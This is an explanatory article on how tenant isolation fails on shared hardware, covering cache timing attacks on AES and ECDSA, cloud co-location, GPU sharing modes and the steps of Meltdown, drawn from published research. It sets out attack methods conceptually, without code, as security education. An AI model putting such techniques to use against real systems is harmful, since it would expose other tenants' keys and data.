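# Side Channels, Rowhammer and Virtual Machine Escapes: How Isolation Fails on Shared Hardware

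## How can tenants be kept apart on one machine, and what can go wrong?

Isolation means separating programs that run on the same machine so that none of them can read, change or disturb another's work without permission. Cloud computing depends on it because a provider rents parts of one large server to many customers, or tenants, who have no reason to trust each other. The processor and the system software keep tenants apart by enforcing logical access control, a set of rules about which program may read or write which data.

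Researchers have defeated this separation many times on machines where the rules were correct. Some have worked out a neighbour's encryption key by timing their own memory accesses. Others have changed memory they had no right to write by repeatedly reading their own. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do much of the computing for AI, now also serve several tenants at once, and similar attacks on them have followed.

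Suppose a hospital and a company it doesn't know rent parts of one server. The hospital analyses patient records. The company runs whatever programs it likes and may be hostile. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, lists three kinds of security violation: reading information without authority, changing it without authority, and preventing an authorised user from using it. The company could change the hospital's data or block access to it without being able to see it.

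### Memory, privilege and virtual machines

A processor works on data in main memory, which is in effect a long row of cells, each numbered with an address. If the neighbour's program could use any address, it could read the patient records. The simplest remedy that Saltzer and Schroeder describe is a hardware register that holds the lowest address a program may use and the length of its range. Extra hardware checks every memory reference against these two values. To stop the program from loading a wider range into the register, the processor also keeps a privileged state bit and accepts a new range only while that bit is on. A user program can turn the bit on only by jumping, in the same step, to a planned entry point in the supervisor, the trusted program that manages the others.

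Modern processors apply the same plan to smaller pieces of memory. Under virtual memory, each program has its own set of addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones using page tables. The operating system keeps these tables, with an entry for each page of memory (commonly 4,096 bytes). Each entry records the page's physical location and whether the program may read it, write to it or run code from it. Address 5000 leads to different physical locations in the hospital's program and the neighbour's, and if a physical page appears in none of the neighbour's tables, the neighbour has no address that leads to it. Privilege levels replace the single bit. The kernel, which is the core of the operating system, runs at a level that lets it change page tables, which ordinary programs cannot do.

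Cloud tenants usually want their own operating system, but an operating system is designed to control a whole machine. A hypervisor is a program that resolves this conflict by running several virtual machines (guests) on one physical machine (the host) and presenting each guest with what looks like a complete computer. Each guest's operating system fills in its page tables as if it controlled the whole server, while the hypervisor maintains a second layer of tables that determines which physical memory the guest's addresses reach. Devices need separate treatment because a network card or GPU can read and write main memory without any processor instruction. A unit called the IOMMU checks the addresses that devices use and limits each device to the memory the hypervisor has assigned to it.

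Page tables control which data a program can access, but not how long an access takes or how the chips store the bits. Main memory is made of DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the chip must refresh it many times a second. The memory cells are arranged in rows, and the chip must activate a whole row to read any bit in it. Fetching data from DRAM can take hundreds of processor cycles, so processors keep copies of recently used data in caches. These are small, fast memories on the processor chip that respond in a few cycles to a few dozen. The hardware fills the caches automatically, without programs choosing the contents, and removes older data to make room.

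Caches belong to the microarchitecture, the internal parts of a processor that affect its speed but not a program's documented results. Even if the hospital's and its neighbour's page tables have no page in common, the two may compete for space in one large cache, and their data may sit in adjacent rows of the same DRAM chip.

### Ways to share a GPU

A GPU does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. It has its own memory and caches, and NVIDIA's GPUs execute instructions on many units called streaming multiprocessors. A program on the main processor starts a GPU kernel, which is a function that runs on the GPU and is unrelated to an operating system's kernel. NVIDIA's *Concepts*, part of its guide to dividing GPUs, compares a GPU context to a process on an ordinary processor, since the context has its own address space and memory allocations.

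The simplest arrangement gives each tenant a whole GPU. The hypervisor assigns the device to one virtual machine (pass-through), the IOMMU restricts what the device can access, and the tenants share only the rest of the server. Much of the GPU may then sit idle. NVIDIA points out that someone testing a small model does not need the 40 GB of memory on an A100, one of its data-centre GPUs.

Time-slicing lets several tenants take turns on one GPU. How well it separates them depends on the software around it. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* (2025) describes time-slicing in Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a cluster of machines. The administrator advertises one GPU as several "replicas", and NVIDIA warns that there is no memory or fault isolation between them. NVIDIA does not explain what it means by a lack of memory isolation, but each GPU context has its own address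 space, so it presumably means that no replica has a reserved share of memory.

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets programs run on the GPU at the same time, as clients of a shared server process. According to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, the clients have fully separate GPU address spaces, but GPU kernels from different clients may execute on the same multiprocessor. The clients also share caches and memory bandwidth, and a fatal fault in one can shut down others. In NVIDIA's example, client A uses one GPU, client C uses another, and client B uses both. A fatal fault in A forces all three to exit, even though C never used A's GPU. MPS normally accepts only clients that belong to one operating-system user, and its multi-user mode removes the isolation between users. NVIDIA's *Multi-Process Service* describes newer, optional controls that partition memory and multiprocessors among clients.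 MPS is still a tool for programs that cooperate, and those of the hospital and its neighbour do not.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the hardware itself. An A100 with 40 GB splits into eight memory slices of 5 GB and seven compute slices, and the smallest instance combines one of each. The number of compute slices comes from the chip's layout. The A100 that *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) examines has seven processing clusters, and each partition needs at least one. NVIDIA (2025) lists a maximum of seven instances for most of its data-centre GPUs and four for some smaller models. The operator can split a GPU instance further into compute instances, which have their own multiprocessors but share memory and other engines, so a tenant offered "an instance" should ask which kind it is.

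NVIDIA's *Introduction* to MIG says that each on-chip network port, level-2 cache bank, memory controller and DRAM address bus belongs to a single instance, and that MIG ensures one client cannot affect another's work or scheduling. This is an isolation claim, an assertion by a vendor or operator that one tenant cannot read, change or disturb another's work. Cloud operators act on such claims; Microsoft, for example, recommends MIG for production workloads on its Kubernetes service and time-slicing for experimentation.

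Virtual GPUs (vGPUs) bring these methods to virtual machines. A manager in the hypervisor gives each guest what appears to be its own GPU and reserves a fixed part of the physical GPU's memory for it. According to NVIDIA's *Overview* of the product, vGPUs can take turns on the whole GPU, each have their own MIG instance, or, on two recent models, take turns inside one MIG instance. NVIDIA claims strong hardware isolation of memory and faults for the time-sliced version, but says that time-slicing under Kubernetes lacks both. The hospital can therefore infer very little about its protection from the term "time-slicing" alone.

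### Confinement and common mechanisms

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can let somebody else's program work on private data and be sure that it passes nothing on to its owner. The program could leak data obviously, by writing it to a file in the owner's directory, or less obviously, by encoding it in the bill it sends or in whether a file is open or closed. In Lampson's last example, the program varies its paging rate (how often it moves pages between memory and disk), and another program reads the message from the system's performance. He called paths like this covert channels, "those not intended for information transfer at all". A confined program that called no other program could not leak, but he thought this rule quite impractical, since even paging and time-slicing involve the supervisor. The supervisor could instead make the program's visible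 behaviour follow a pattern set by the customer, for example by slowing it down. This may take a lot of resources, so Lampson suggested that customers who can accept some leakage could use less by only limiting how much a covert channel can carry.

Two years later Saltzer and Schroeder included "least common mechanism" among their eight design principles for protection. Under this principle, designers should minimise the amount of mechanism that more than one user shares and all users depend on. They wrote that every such mechanism "represents a potential information path between users". Its designers must also satisfy every user that it is safe, which is presumably harder than satisfying one or a few. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended putting a procedure in a library, where each user can treat it as their own, rather than in the supervisor, where it serves everybody. A cloud provider has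 a financial reason to do the opposite, because its savings come from sharing.

Covert channels and side channels depend on the same physical effects, but current usage distinguishes them. In a covert channel, a sender and a receiver cooperate to communicate although the rules forbid it; Lampson's leaking program is the sender. In a side channel, an observer infers a victim's data without the victim's cooperation, from an unintended effect of the victim's activity, such as timing. If the neighbour has smuggled a malicious program into the hospital's virtual machine, that program can use a covert channel to get records out. Without such a program, the neighbour needs a side channel, and the hospital's own software must happen to behave differently depending on the secret. A working covert channel is therefore good evidence that an effect crosses the boundary between tenants, but much weaker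 evidence that an outsider could learn anything valuable from it.

### How much a channel can carry

Noise does not close a covert channel, but it does slow it down. The usual measure is capacity, the highest rate at which information can get through reliably:

C = R(1 − H(e))

R is the raw bit rate, e is the share of bits that arrive wrong, and H is the binary entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

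H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

*BandwidthBreach* (2023), a study of covert channels in processor caches, uses this formula to rate its channels. The formula assumes that each bit flips independently and that zeros and ones flip equally often, a model called the binary symmetric channel.

*Quantum Shannon Theory* (2016) explains where the term 1 − H(e) comes from. Of n transmitted bits, about ne flip, so the receiver may see any of roughly 2^(nH(e)) likely versions of each message. Only 2^n strings of n bits exist, so if the likely versions of different messages must not overlap, there is room for about 2^n / 2^(nH(e)) = 2^(n(1 − H(e))) messages. The n bits therefore carry n(1 − H(e)) bits of information. No code can reliably do better, but some codes for long messages come arbitrarily close.

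A channel that sends 2,000 bits a second with 5% errors has a capacity of about 1,430 bits a second, since H(0.05) is about 0.286. The capacity falls by more than 5% because the positions of the wrong bits are unknown. At 20% errors the capacity is about 560 bits a second, and at 50%, where each received bit is as likely to be wrong as right, it is zero.

Measured rates vary widely with the boundary the signal crosses. The channel in *Sync+Sync* (2023) uses fsync, an operating-system call that forces data out to storage. On a single disk partition it sends one bit every 50 microseconds with about 0.4% errors, which by the formula gives about 19,000 bits a second. Between virtual machines it reaches at most about 1,200 bits a second. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) report roughly 8,500 bits a second between MIG instances on NVIDIA's Grace Hopper, a module that joins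 a processor and a GPU. They exploited the machinery that moves memory pages between the two. NVIDIA does not list this machinery among the parts that MIG assigns to a single instance.

At 8,500 bits a second, a 256-bit encryption key takes about 0.03 seconds to send, while a gigabyte of patient records takes about eleven days. Lampson's easier option of limiting a channel's capacity therefore protects large bodies of data much better than short secrets. But a neighbour that already has an encrypted copy of the records may need only the key.

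### Four ways to fail under correct rules

Saltzer and Schroeder define complete isolation as a division into compartments between which no information or control can flow. They use "protection" more narrowly, to mean controlling which running programs can access stored information. They warned that mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can give false confidence in the whole system, and that an attacker might wait for an accidental hardware failure or search for an error in the implementation. Attackers have since found that they can cause such failures deliberately. Even if every page table on the server is correct and no entry gives the neighbour access to the hospital's memory, the neighbour still has four ways around these access rules.

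The processor checks whether a program may read an address, but it does not control who can learn how long the read took, so information can leak through timing. In a cache timing attack, the neighbour times permitted accesses to its own memory and infers from the delays which parts of the shared cache the hospital's program has used.

In other cases the check exists, but it takes effect too late, or the processor bypasses it in work that it later cancels. Processors run instructions before they know whether the program will need them or is allowed to have their results. If the program doesn't need them or isn't allowed the results, the processor discards the results, but this cancelled work, called transient execution, leaves traces in the caches. In Meltdown, a forbidden read passes data to later instructions before the processor blocks it. In Spectre, the processor guesses wrongly and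 runs past a check in the victim's own code. Both attacks usually also need to time cache accesses to recover the data from the traces.

Rowhammer attacks the stored data behind the check. A program repeatedly activates some rows of DRAM, which disturbs the charge in nearby rows until bits there flip, even though the program never writes to them. The flipped bits may belong to the hospital or to a page table, which is also stored in DRAM. If they change a page table, the processor will enforce the altered entry.

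Finally, the program that enforces the policy may itself contain a flaw. A hypervisor has to handle requests from its guests, for instance when it imitates a disk or a network card, and a mistake in that code can let a guest take control of the hypervisor or the host. This is called a virtual machine escape. The failure is in software that all the tenants share. The processor still works as documented, but it is running a privileged program that the attacker now controls. Driver software that serves several tenants of one GPU is vulnerable in the same way. Correcting the hypervisor's code removes the flaw completely, whereas no software update can change the close spacing of DRAM cells that makes Rowhammer possible.

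## How does a shared cache reveal what another program is doing?

With a cache timing attack, the hospital's neighbour can learn which parts of a shared cache the hospital's program has used, but not what data they hold. That can be enough to work out an encryption key, as Osvik, Shamir and Tromer described in *Cache Attacks and Countermeasures* (2005). The later journal version, *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures* (Tromer, Osvik and Shamir, 2009), explains more generally that virtual memory protects the data in the cache but does not fully protect the pattern of a program's memory accesses.

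### Lines, sets and misses

Caches hold memory in fixed-size blocks, commonly 64 bytes, and each block fills one cache line. If a program reads a byte whose block is already in the cache, the read is a hit. Otherwise it is a miss, and the processor fetches the whole block from further away. Tromer and colleagues give about 0.3 nanoseconds for a hit in the innermost cache and 50 to 150 nanoseconds for a read from main memory. Any program that can read the processor's cycle counter can tell the two apart by timing the read.

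A block cannot go just anywhere in the cache. If a line holds B bytes and the cache consists of S sets with W lines each, the block that starts at address a can only go into set number

⌊a / B⌋ mod S

The first-level cache of the Athlon 64, one of the processors in their experiments, has B = 64, S = 512 and W = 2, for a total of 65,536 bytes. Blocks whose addresses are 32,768 bytes apart map to the same set. Since the set has room for only two lines, loading a third such block pushes out, or evicts, one of the others. The formula does not depend on who owns the memory, so the neighbour's data can evict the hospital's and vice versa.

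Prime+Probe measures this competition. The neighbour reads enough of its own memory to fill a cache set (the prime step) and waits while the hospital's program runs. It then reads the same memory again and times each read (the probe step). A slow read means that another program has used the set and evicted one of the neighbour's lines. If every read is fast, nothing has disturbed the set. Repeating this over many sets shows which ones were used during the wait.

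The neighbour needs a clock and must share a cache with the victim, but they don't need to share data because the neighbour accesses only its own memory. It gets a somewhat coarse picture of the victim's accesses, because many of the victim's memory blocks belong to the same cache set and a third program's accesses look the same as the victim's.

### From cache lines to an AES key

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a cipher that turns 16-byte blocks of data, the plaintext, into ciphertext. With a 16-byte key, it puts each block through ten rounds of mixing. Fast software versions replace most of the arithmetic with lookups in tables computed in advance. The version that Tromer and colleagues attacked uses four main tables, each with 256 entries of 4 bytes. Each table therefore takes up 1,024 bytes, or 16 cache lines of 16 entries.

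In the first round, the program combines each plaintext byte p with a key byte k and looks up the table entry with the number

index = p ⊕ k

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Since a line holds 16 entries, the top four bits of the index are the line number. Suppose the key byte is 01011010 and the plaintext byte is 00110001. The index is then 01101011, or 107, which is in line 6 (0110 in binary). An attacker who knows the plaintext and sees the program touch line 6 computes 0110 ⊕ 0011 = 0101, the top half of the key byte. The bottom half only affects which entry within the line the program reads, and the attacker can't see that because the cache loads the whole line. The first round can therefore reveal four bits of each of the 16 key bytes, or 64 of the key's 128 bits.

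In practice the attacker doesn't see the first round on its own. The program looks things up in each table 36 times over the first nine rounds, and the attacker sees only which lines it touched in total. So the attacker tests guesses. A guess at the top half of a key byte predicts, for every known plaintext, one line that the program must touch. If the guess is right, the program touches that line every time. If it is wrong, the line is touched only when one of the other 35 lookups happens to hit it, and the chance that none of them does is

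(1 − 1/16)³⁵ ≈ 0.104

If a guess is wrong, the predicted line stays untouched in about one test in ten, and the attacker can then discard the guess. After 42 tests, a wrong guess has about a 1% chance of surviving.

That leaves 64 unknown bits, too many to search. Tromer and colleagues get the rest from the second round, where certain lookups depend on the unknown halves of four key bytes. Those four halves have 16⁴ = 65,536 possible combinations, which the attacker can test against the same kind of measurements. Four such lookups cover all 16 key bytes, so the attacker tests about 262,000 combinations instead of 2⁶⁴.

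Tromer and colleagues tried this on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and on dm-crypt, the disk encryption built into Linux. They also tried a simpler measurement called Evict+Time, in which the attacker evicts one cache set and then times the victim's whole encryption. The encryption takes longer if it uses that set.

| Measurement | Target and processor | Memory layout | Needed for the full key |
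|---|---|---|---|
| Prime+Probe | OpenSSL, Athlon 64 | known | 300 encryptions (13 ms) |
| Prime+Probe | OpenSSL, Athlon 64 | unknown | 8,000 encryptions |
| Prime+Probe | OpenSSL, Pentium 4E | known | 16,000 encryptions |
| Prime+Probe | dm-crypt, Athlon 64 | known | 800 file writes (65 ms), 3 s of analysis |
| Evict+Time | OpenSSL, Athlon 64 | – | about 500,000 samples (half a minute) |

Prime+Probe does much better than Evict+Time because it inspects every cache set after a single encryption, and because the attacker times a short operation of its own. Evict+Time times the victim's code, so it also picks up every unrelated delay there. In the dm-crypt experiment, the attacker recovered the key to the whole encrypted disk with only permission to write to one ordinary file on it. The researchers had set up the disk in a mode that encrypts each block separately, which suits the attack. They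 expected the attack to be less efficient in the recommended mode, though perhaps still feasible.

### Early doubts

Bernstein had found a related attack independently. In an early version of *Cache-timing attacks on AES*, Bernstein (2004) warned that it is hard to write software that looks up an array element in a time that doesn't depend on which element it is. In *AES cache timing attack*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Bernstein (2005) reported that he had obtained 105 key bits from timings and then searched the remaining 2²³ possible keys (about 8.4 million). His program compared encryption times with reference times from an identical machine whose key he knew, and it did not manipulate the cache.

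In *AES cache timing attack*, a message in the same discussion, Gutmann (2005) objected that Bernstein's victim was a server "custom-written to act as an oracle for the attacker", and that a real server for secure web or login connections would respond to a stray packet by closing the connection. The objection has some merit. When Tromer and colleagues ran Bernstein's code against dm-crypt, they found no signal after ten hours. But their own Prime+Probe attack succeeded on the same system within seconds, even though dm-crypt is an ordinary service that wasn't written to help attackers.

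On another mailing list a few months later, Koch (2005), in *AES sidechannel attack by Osvik/Shamir/Tromer*, made the same complaint about oracles and added that private keys don't belong on a multi-user machine anyway, since its administrator can read them. Tromer and colleagues had a partial answer to the complaint, because one of their attacks needs no interaction with the victim. It uses simultaneous multithreading, which lets one processor core run two programs at once. The attacker watched the cache while OpenSSL encrypted English text on the same core, and after a minute had 45.7 bits of information about the key. The attacker didn't know the text, but could use the fact that the lowercase letters from a to o all begin with the same four bits.

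Koch's advice about multi-user machines was sensible, but cloud customers can follow it only by renting whole machines. The hospital may be willing to trust the provider's administrators, but it has no such reason to trust another company using the same machine.

### Flush+Reload

If the attacker and victim share some memory as well as a cache, the attacker can monitor a single cache line. An operating system often keeps one copy of a library in memory for all the programs that use it, and a hypervisor can save space by merging identical pages from different virtual machines, which is called deduplication. This sharing looks harmless because nobody can write to the shared copy and it contains no secrets.

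In Flush+Reload, the attacker picks a line in the shared library and removes it from the cache with a special instruction (flush). The attacker waits while the victim works, then reads the line and times the read (reload). A fast read means the victim has used the line since the flush. The method requires shared memory and the flush instruction, which JavaScript, for example, doesn't offer (TU Graz lecture slides, 2025).

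The line may hold program code, since processors also fetch instructions through caches. Suppose a signing program goes through its key bit by bit and calls a certain function only when the bit is 1. An attacker who flushes and reloads that function's first line quickly enough can read the key in order from a single signature, whereas recovering an AES key took hundreds of encryptions. Yarom and Falkner (2014), in *FLUSH+RELOAD*, recovered on average 96.7% of a secret key's bits by observing one signature or decryption. They tested the attack between programs under one operating system and between separate virtual machines. They used the last-level cache, which all of a processor's cores share, so the attacker did not have to run on the victim's core.

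Cloud providers can prevent Flush+Reload and its variants by not sharing memory between tenants, and the only drawback is losing the memory that sharing saved. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) reports that providers have done this by disabling deduplication between tenants. Providers also generally avoid running different tenants on the same core at the same time. Prime+Probe on the last-level cache still works despite both measures, because it needs neither shared memory nor a shared core.

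### Finding the victim's machine

The neighbour in these examples is already on the hospital's server, but a real attacker has to get there. In *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (2009), Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues showed that a customer of Amazon's EC2 service, which rents out virtual machines, could map the service's internal infrastructure well enough to work out where a target was likely to be running. They also developed ways to place their own virtual machine on the same host. Physical separation inside a large data centre protects a tenant less than the centre's size suggests, because the provider's placement software follows rules that customers can learn about by renting machines and observing where they end up.

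In 2015, İnci and colleagues used Prime+Probe on EC2 to extract keys for RSA, a common public-key cipher. Zhao and colleagues point out that this attack would not work in today's clouds. It took a long time and relied on huge pages, which give a program control over more bits of its physical addresses. It also relied on an inclusive last-level cache, which holds a copy of everything in the cores' private caches, so evicting a line from it also removes that line from the victim's core. Intel's server processors dropped this design with the Skylake-SP generation.

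Zhao and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Run, where customers upload a program and Google starts short-lived copies of it to handle incoming requests. They assumed the attacker's code was already running on the victim's host, because their earlier paper had shown how to achieve this on Cloud Run. The attacker was an ordinary customer who could trigger the victim's program by sending it requests.

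Most of the servers studied had a last-level cache with 28 slices of 2,048 sets each, or 57,344 sets in total. To watch one set, the attacker needs an eviction set, which is a group of its own addresses that map to that cache set and fill it. But the attacker controls only the lowest 12 bits of a physical address, and the processor chooses the slice using a complicated function of nearly all the bits. The attacker therefore has to find eviction sets by trial and error, loading a target address, reading a batch of candidate addresses, and checking whether the target is still in the cache.

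Noise makes this test unreliable, because another tenant may have evicted the target. The researchers counted 11.5 background accesses per millisecond to each cache set on Cloud Run, compared with 0.29 on a quiet laboratory machine. The best existing method found an eviction set in 98.8% of attempts in the laboratory but only 56.0% in the cloud, and it did little better between three and five in the morning. Finding eviction sets for the whole cache would have taken about 14.6 hours, but Cloud Run cuts off a request after one hour at most.

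Their improvement relies on the second-level cache, which belongs to a single core. Some of the address bits that determine a set in this cache also determine the set in the last-level cache, so two addresses that never compete in the smaller cache can't compete in the larger one either. The attacker can therefore discard about 15 of every 16 candidates before the main search, which works by repeated halving. If the first n candidates evict the target, the attacker tries fewer, and otherwise more, until it finds an address needed for the eviction. Shorter tests also leave less time for other tenants to interfere. Covering the whole cache now took 2.4 minutes, with a median success rate of 99.1%.

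Since the new caches are not inclusive, the attacker watched the snoop filter, a neighbouring shared directory of the lines that only a core's private caches hold. It divides addresses into sets the same way as the last-level cache. When the processor removes an entry from this directory, it also evicts the line from the victim's core.

The attacker still had to find the one cache set that mattered. Counting accesses didn't identify it. In one example, the right set had 50 accesses in 100 microseconds and a wrong one had 48. The victim's signing loop, however, took about 9,700 processor cycles for each secret bit, with an extra access halfway through for some bits. On a 2 GHz processor, accesses 4,850 cycles apart recur about 410,000 times a second. When the researchers analyzed the recorded accesses by frequency, the right set had a clear peak at 0.41 MHz, while the other tenants' irregular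 accesses had none.

The victim signed messages with ECDSA, a signature algorithm that uses a fresh secret number, the nonce, for each signature. Someone who knows enough bits of several nonces can calculate the permanent signing key. In 52 trials with attacker and victim on the same host, the researchers picked up a signal in 47 and recorded ten signatures in each. They extracted a median of 81% of the nonce bits, about 460 out of 571, and on average 3% of the extracted bits were wrong. Once the attacker was on the host, the attack took 19 seconds on average. The researchers did not go on to calculate the key, but earlier papers describe how to do so from the nonce bits.

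### Is the attack practical?

Zhao and colleagues report that Amazon's description of its EC2 security design dismisses Prime+Probe on the last-level cache as impractical. The usual reasons are noise and unknown placement, but the Zhao results weaken the argument from noise for at least one large provider. Noise made the existing methods too slow and unreliable on Cloud Run, but it didn't remove the signal, and better methods cut the time for finding eviction sets for the whole cache from hours to minutes. A provider that relies on noise assumes that nobody will improve the methods further.

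Placement works better as a defence when the attacker wants one particular victim, but it is still not reliable. On Cloud Run, a service that runs many copies gives an attacker many chances to share a host with it, and attackers using the researchers' earlier techniques shared hosts with a large portion of a victim's copies.

The experiment was limited to the researchers' own victim, which ran OpenSSL 1.0.1e, a deprecated version with a known weakness. The attacker knew the layout of the library, which is realistic for public software, and so had to search only 896 cache sets. When the researchers searched the whole cache instead, they found a useful set in 73.9% of attempts and needed three minutes on average. They think Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds may be vulnerable too, but they tested only Google's. They showed that the cloud no longer protects leaky code, but not that well-written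 encryption code leaks.

### Constant-time code

To defend against timing attacks, the loop in that old OpenSSL code performs the same operations whether the secret bit is 0 or 1, so the total time doesn't reveal the bit. But the instructions for the two cases are in different cache lines, and the attacker could tell which lines the processor fetched.

Constant-time programming therefore requires that neither the order of a program's instructions nor the memory addresses it uses depend on a secret. The program must also avoid giving secrets to instructions whose duration depends on their inputs, such as multiplication on some processors. Despite the name, the total running time may still vary for reasons unrelated to the secret.

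For AES, the cleanest solution is to avoid tables. Tromer and colleagues estimate that computing everything with logical operations makes encryption more than ten times slower. Bitslicing, which encrypts several blocks side by side, recovers most of the lost speed, but only if the blocks don't depend on each other. The program can also keep its tables and read from all 16 lines at every lookup, but this is slow. Many processors now have instructions that perform AES in hardware, which are fast and use no table lookups.

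Fixes that slow encryption less tend to leave gaps. Reading one entry from every cache line works only if the processor leaks nothing finer than which line was read, and the Athlon 64 leaks finer detail. Replacing the four tables with a single 1,024-byte one makes the first-round attack need about 3,400 times as much data, which Tromer and colleagues call "inconvenient but certainly feasible". Loading all the tables into the cache beforehand does little against an attacker who can evict them again during encryption. *CacheSniper* (2020) used precisely timed evictions to attack AES code in OpenSSL and key-handling code in wolfSSL, another library, both of which were considered protected. OpenSSL 3.0.9 still includes table-based AES, and *Evict+Spec+Time* recovered the top four bits of a key byte from AES of this kind after 250 decryptions.

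The larger gap is software that isn't written this way. The hospital can choose a constant-time encryption library, but its database and analysis programs branch and look things up according to the contents of patient records. Tromer and colleagues stress that cache attacks may apply to any program, and that even knowing which programs someone is running can be sensitive. Careful code also controls only the instructions it is supposed to execute, and transient execution can add others that leave traces in the same caches.

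### Dividing the cache

The provider can also protect ordinary software by stopping tenants from competing for the same cache sets. Page colouring is one way to do this without new hardware. When the operating system or hypervisor hands out physical pages, it chooses some of the address bits that determine the set number. Pages that differ in these bits, their "colour", never share a set. On the Skylake-SP servers there are five such bits for the last-level cache, so a hypervisor could sort pages into 32 colours and give the hospital and its neighbour different ones. The drawback is that colouring divides memory along with the cache, so a tenant with one colour gets 1/32 of the cache and can use only 1/32 of the machine's memory.

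Colouring doesn't work in many first-level caches because every page covers every set, so all pages have the same colour. The provider then has to keep tenants from sharing a core or empty the cache whenever it switches between them. Processor designers can instead reserve part of each set for each program, much as MIG reserves cache banks on a GPU. Zhao and colleagues note that partitioning often needs complex hardware and slows programs down considerably. Other designs scramble the relation between addresses and sets, which slows programs less but, in their judgement, doesn't give comprehensive security.

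Any partition also has to cover every shared structure, including those that hold no data. The attack on Cloud Run watched the snoop filter, so dividing only the cache lines among tenants would presumably not have stopped it. Shared state outside the caches can also affect timing. Tromer and colleagues considered switching the cache off, which would slow encryption about 100-fold, and found that the state of the DRAM chips might still provide a slow side channel.

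## How do Meltdown and Spectre read memory that the processor's checks forbid?

Meltdown and Spectre can extract a secret even from code whose memory accesses don't depend on it, which cache timing alone can't do. In both attacks, transient instructions, which the processor runs and later cancels, read the secret and use its value to choose which cache line to load. The attacker then times memory accesses to find out which line was loaded, and this reveals the value. The hospital's constant-time encryption library doesn't prevent this, because the attacker reads the key itself instead of observing how the library uses it.

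### Instructions that run too early

A processor must produce the same results as if it had carried out a program's instructions one at a time, in order. Actually working that way would be slow, because a single read from main memory could delay every later instruction for hundreds of cycles. Fast processors therefore use out-of-order execution, in which they keep a queue of upcoming instructions and start each one as soon as its inputs and a suitable part of the processor are available. Finished instructions wait in a reorder buffer until the processor retires them, or makes their results permanent, in program order. If an instruction causes a fault, for example by reading a forbidden page, the processor deals with the fault when that instruction is due to retire. It then discards the results of all later instructions and hands control to the operating system.

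At a conditional branch, such as an "if" in a program, the next instruction may depend on a value the processor does not have yet. A branch predictor predicts the path from the outcomes of earlier branches. The processor saves a copy of its registers, which hold the values it is working on, and starts executing instructions on the predicted path. This speculative execution saves time when the prediction is correct. When it is wrong, the processor restores the saved registers and has lost little time, because it would otherwise have been idle.

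When the processor cancels transient instructions, it undoes their effect on registers and memory but doesn't remove the lines they loaded into the cache. Designers had little reason to remove those lines, since a program's documented results don't depend on what the caches hold. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) says people had assumed that the processor's wrong guesses had no security implications.

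In *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues demonstrated this leftover trace with a program that deliberately causes a fault. The next instruction would read from page 84 of a 256-page array, but the fault always diverts the program before it gets there. When the researchers then timed a read from each page, 255 reads were slow and the one from page 84 was fast. The processor had run the instruction following the faulting one and cancelled it, but left its data in the cache.

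### Meltdown

Before 2018, the major operating systems mapped the kernel's memory in every program's page tables and marked those pages so that only privileged code could use them. This avoided switching page tables each time a program called the kernel. Because the kernel also needs to access every program's memory, Linux and macOS included all of the machine's physical memory in this mapping, and Windows included most of it. An ordinary program's address space therefore contained other programs' data, and only a permission bit in each page table entry stopped the program from reading it.

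Meltdown gets past this bit in three steps:

1. The attacker's program tries to read a byte at a kernel address. The processor looks up the address and checks the permission bit, and the check fails. On a vulnerable processor, the byte nevertheless reaches the instructions that follow, because the processor only notes the fault and raises it when the read is due to retire.
2. In the short time before that, the following instructions multiply the byte by 4,096 and read that position in an array of 256 pages that belongs to the attacker. If the byte is 84, this loads a line from page 84.
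3. The fault takes effect, and the processor discards the byte and everything computed from it. The attacker's program then times a read from each page of the array. The number of the fast page is the value of the byte.

The array has one page for each possible value because processors often load neighbouring data in advance, but not across page boundaries. If the entries for different values were packed closely together, the processor might also load some of the wrong ones into the cache.

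The fault in step 3 would normally end the attacker's program. To avoid this, the program can handle the fault with its own routine, or have a second process do the forbidden read and crash instead. Some Intel processors also have a feature called TSX, which lets a program group instructions so that either all of them take effect or none do. If a forbidden read occurs inside such a group, the processor undoes the group and raises no fault, which makes the attack much faster.

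Step 3 uses Flush+Reload, but cloud providers can't stop it by refusing to share memory between tenants, because the array belongs to the attacker. The attacker also writes the transient instructions that choose the cache line, so Meltdown uses the cache as a covert channel in which the attacker both sends and receives. It works even if the victim's code is carefully written. It can read every bit of the victim's data, and Lipp and colleagues point out that no encryption algorithm can protect against that.

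Steps 1 and 2 race against the fault, and if the fault wins, the attacker usually reads a zero instead of the secret byte. On one laptop processor, a simple version of the attack wrongly read a zero about 5% of the time, and retrying whenever the result was zero reduced this to 0.67%. The race is easiest to win if the secret is already in the core's own first-level cache. In that case, Lipp and colleagues read 552 kilobytes a second on average on a Core i7-8700K, with about one wrong byte in 10,000. At that speed, reading a gigabyte takes half an hour. When the data was only in main memory, they at first read less than 10 bytes a second on most machines. An improved method reached 3.2 kilobytes a second, which would take three and a half days to read a gigabyte.

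Horn (2018), who found the same flaw at Google's security research team, Project Zero, believed that the attack worked only on data in the first-level cache. Lipp and colleagues tested this by flushing a value from the cache and reloading it only on a different core. They could still read the value, though more slowly, so keeping secrets out of the first-level cache doesn't prevent the attack.

Randomising the kernel's location, a common protection against other attacks, doesn't help much either. On a machine with 8 GB of memory, the attacker needs at most 128 attempts to find the map of physical memory.

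The researchers read kernel memory on Linux, Windows 10 and a Samsung phone, and recovered passwords from Firefox's password store. They also reproduced the attack on virtual machines rented from Amazon and DigitalOcean, but for ethical reasons they didn't read other customers' memory.

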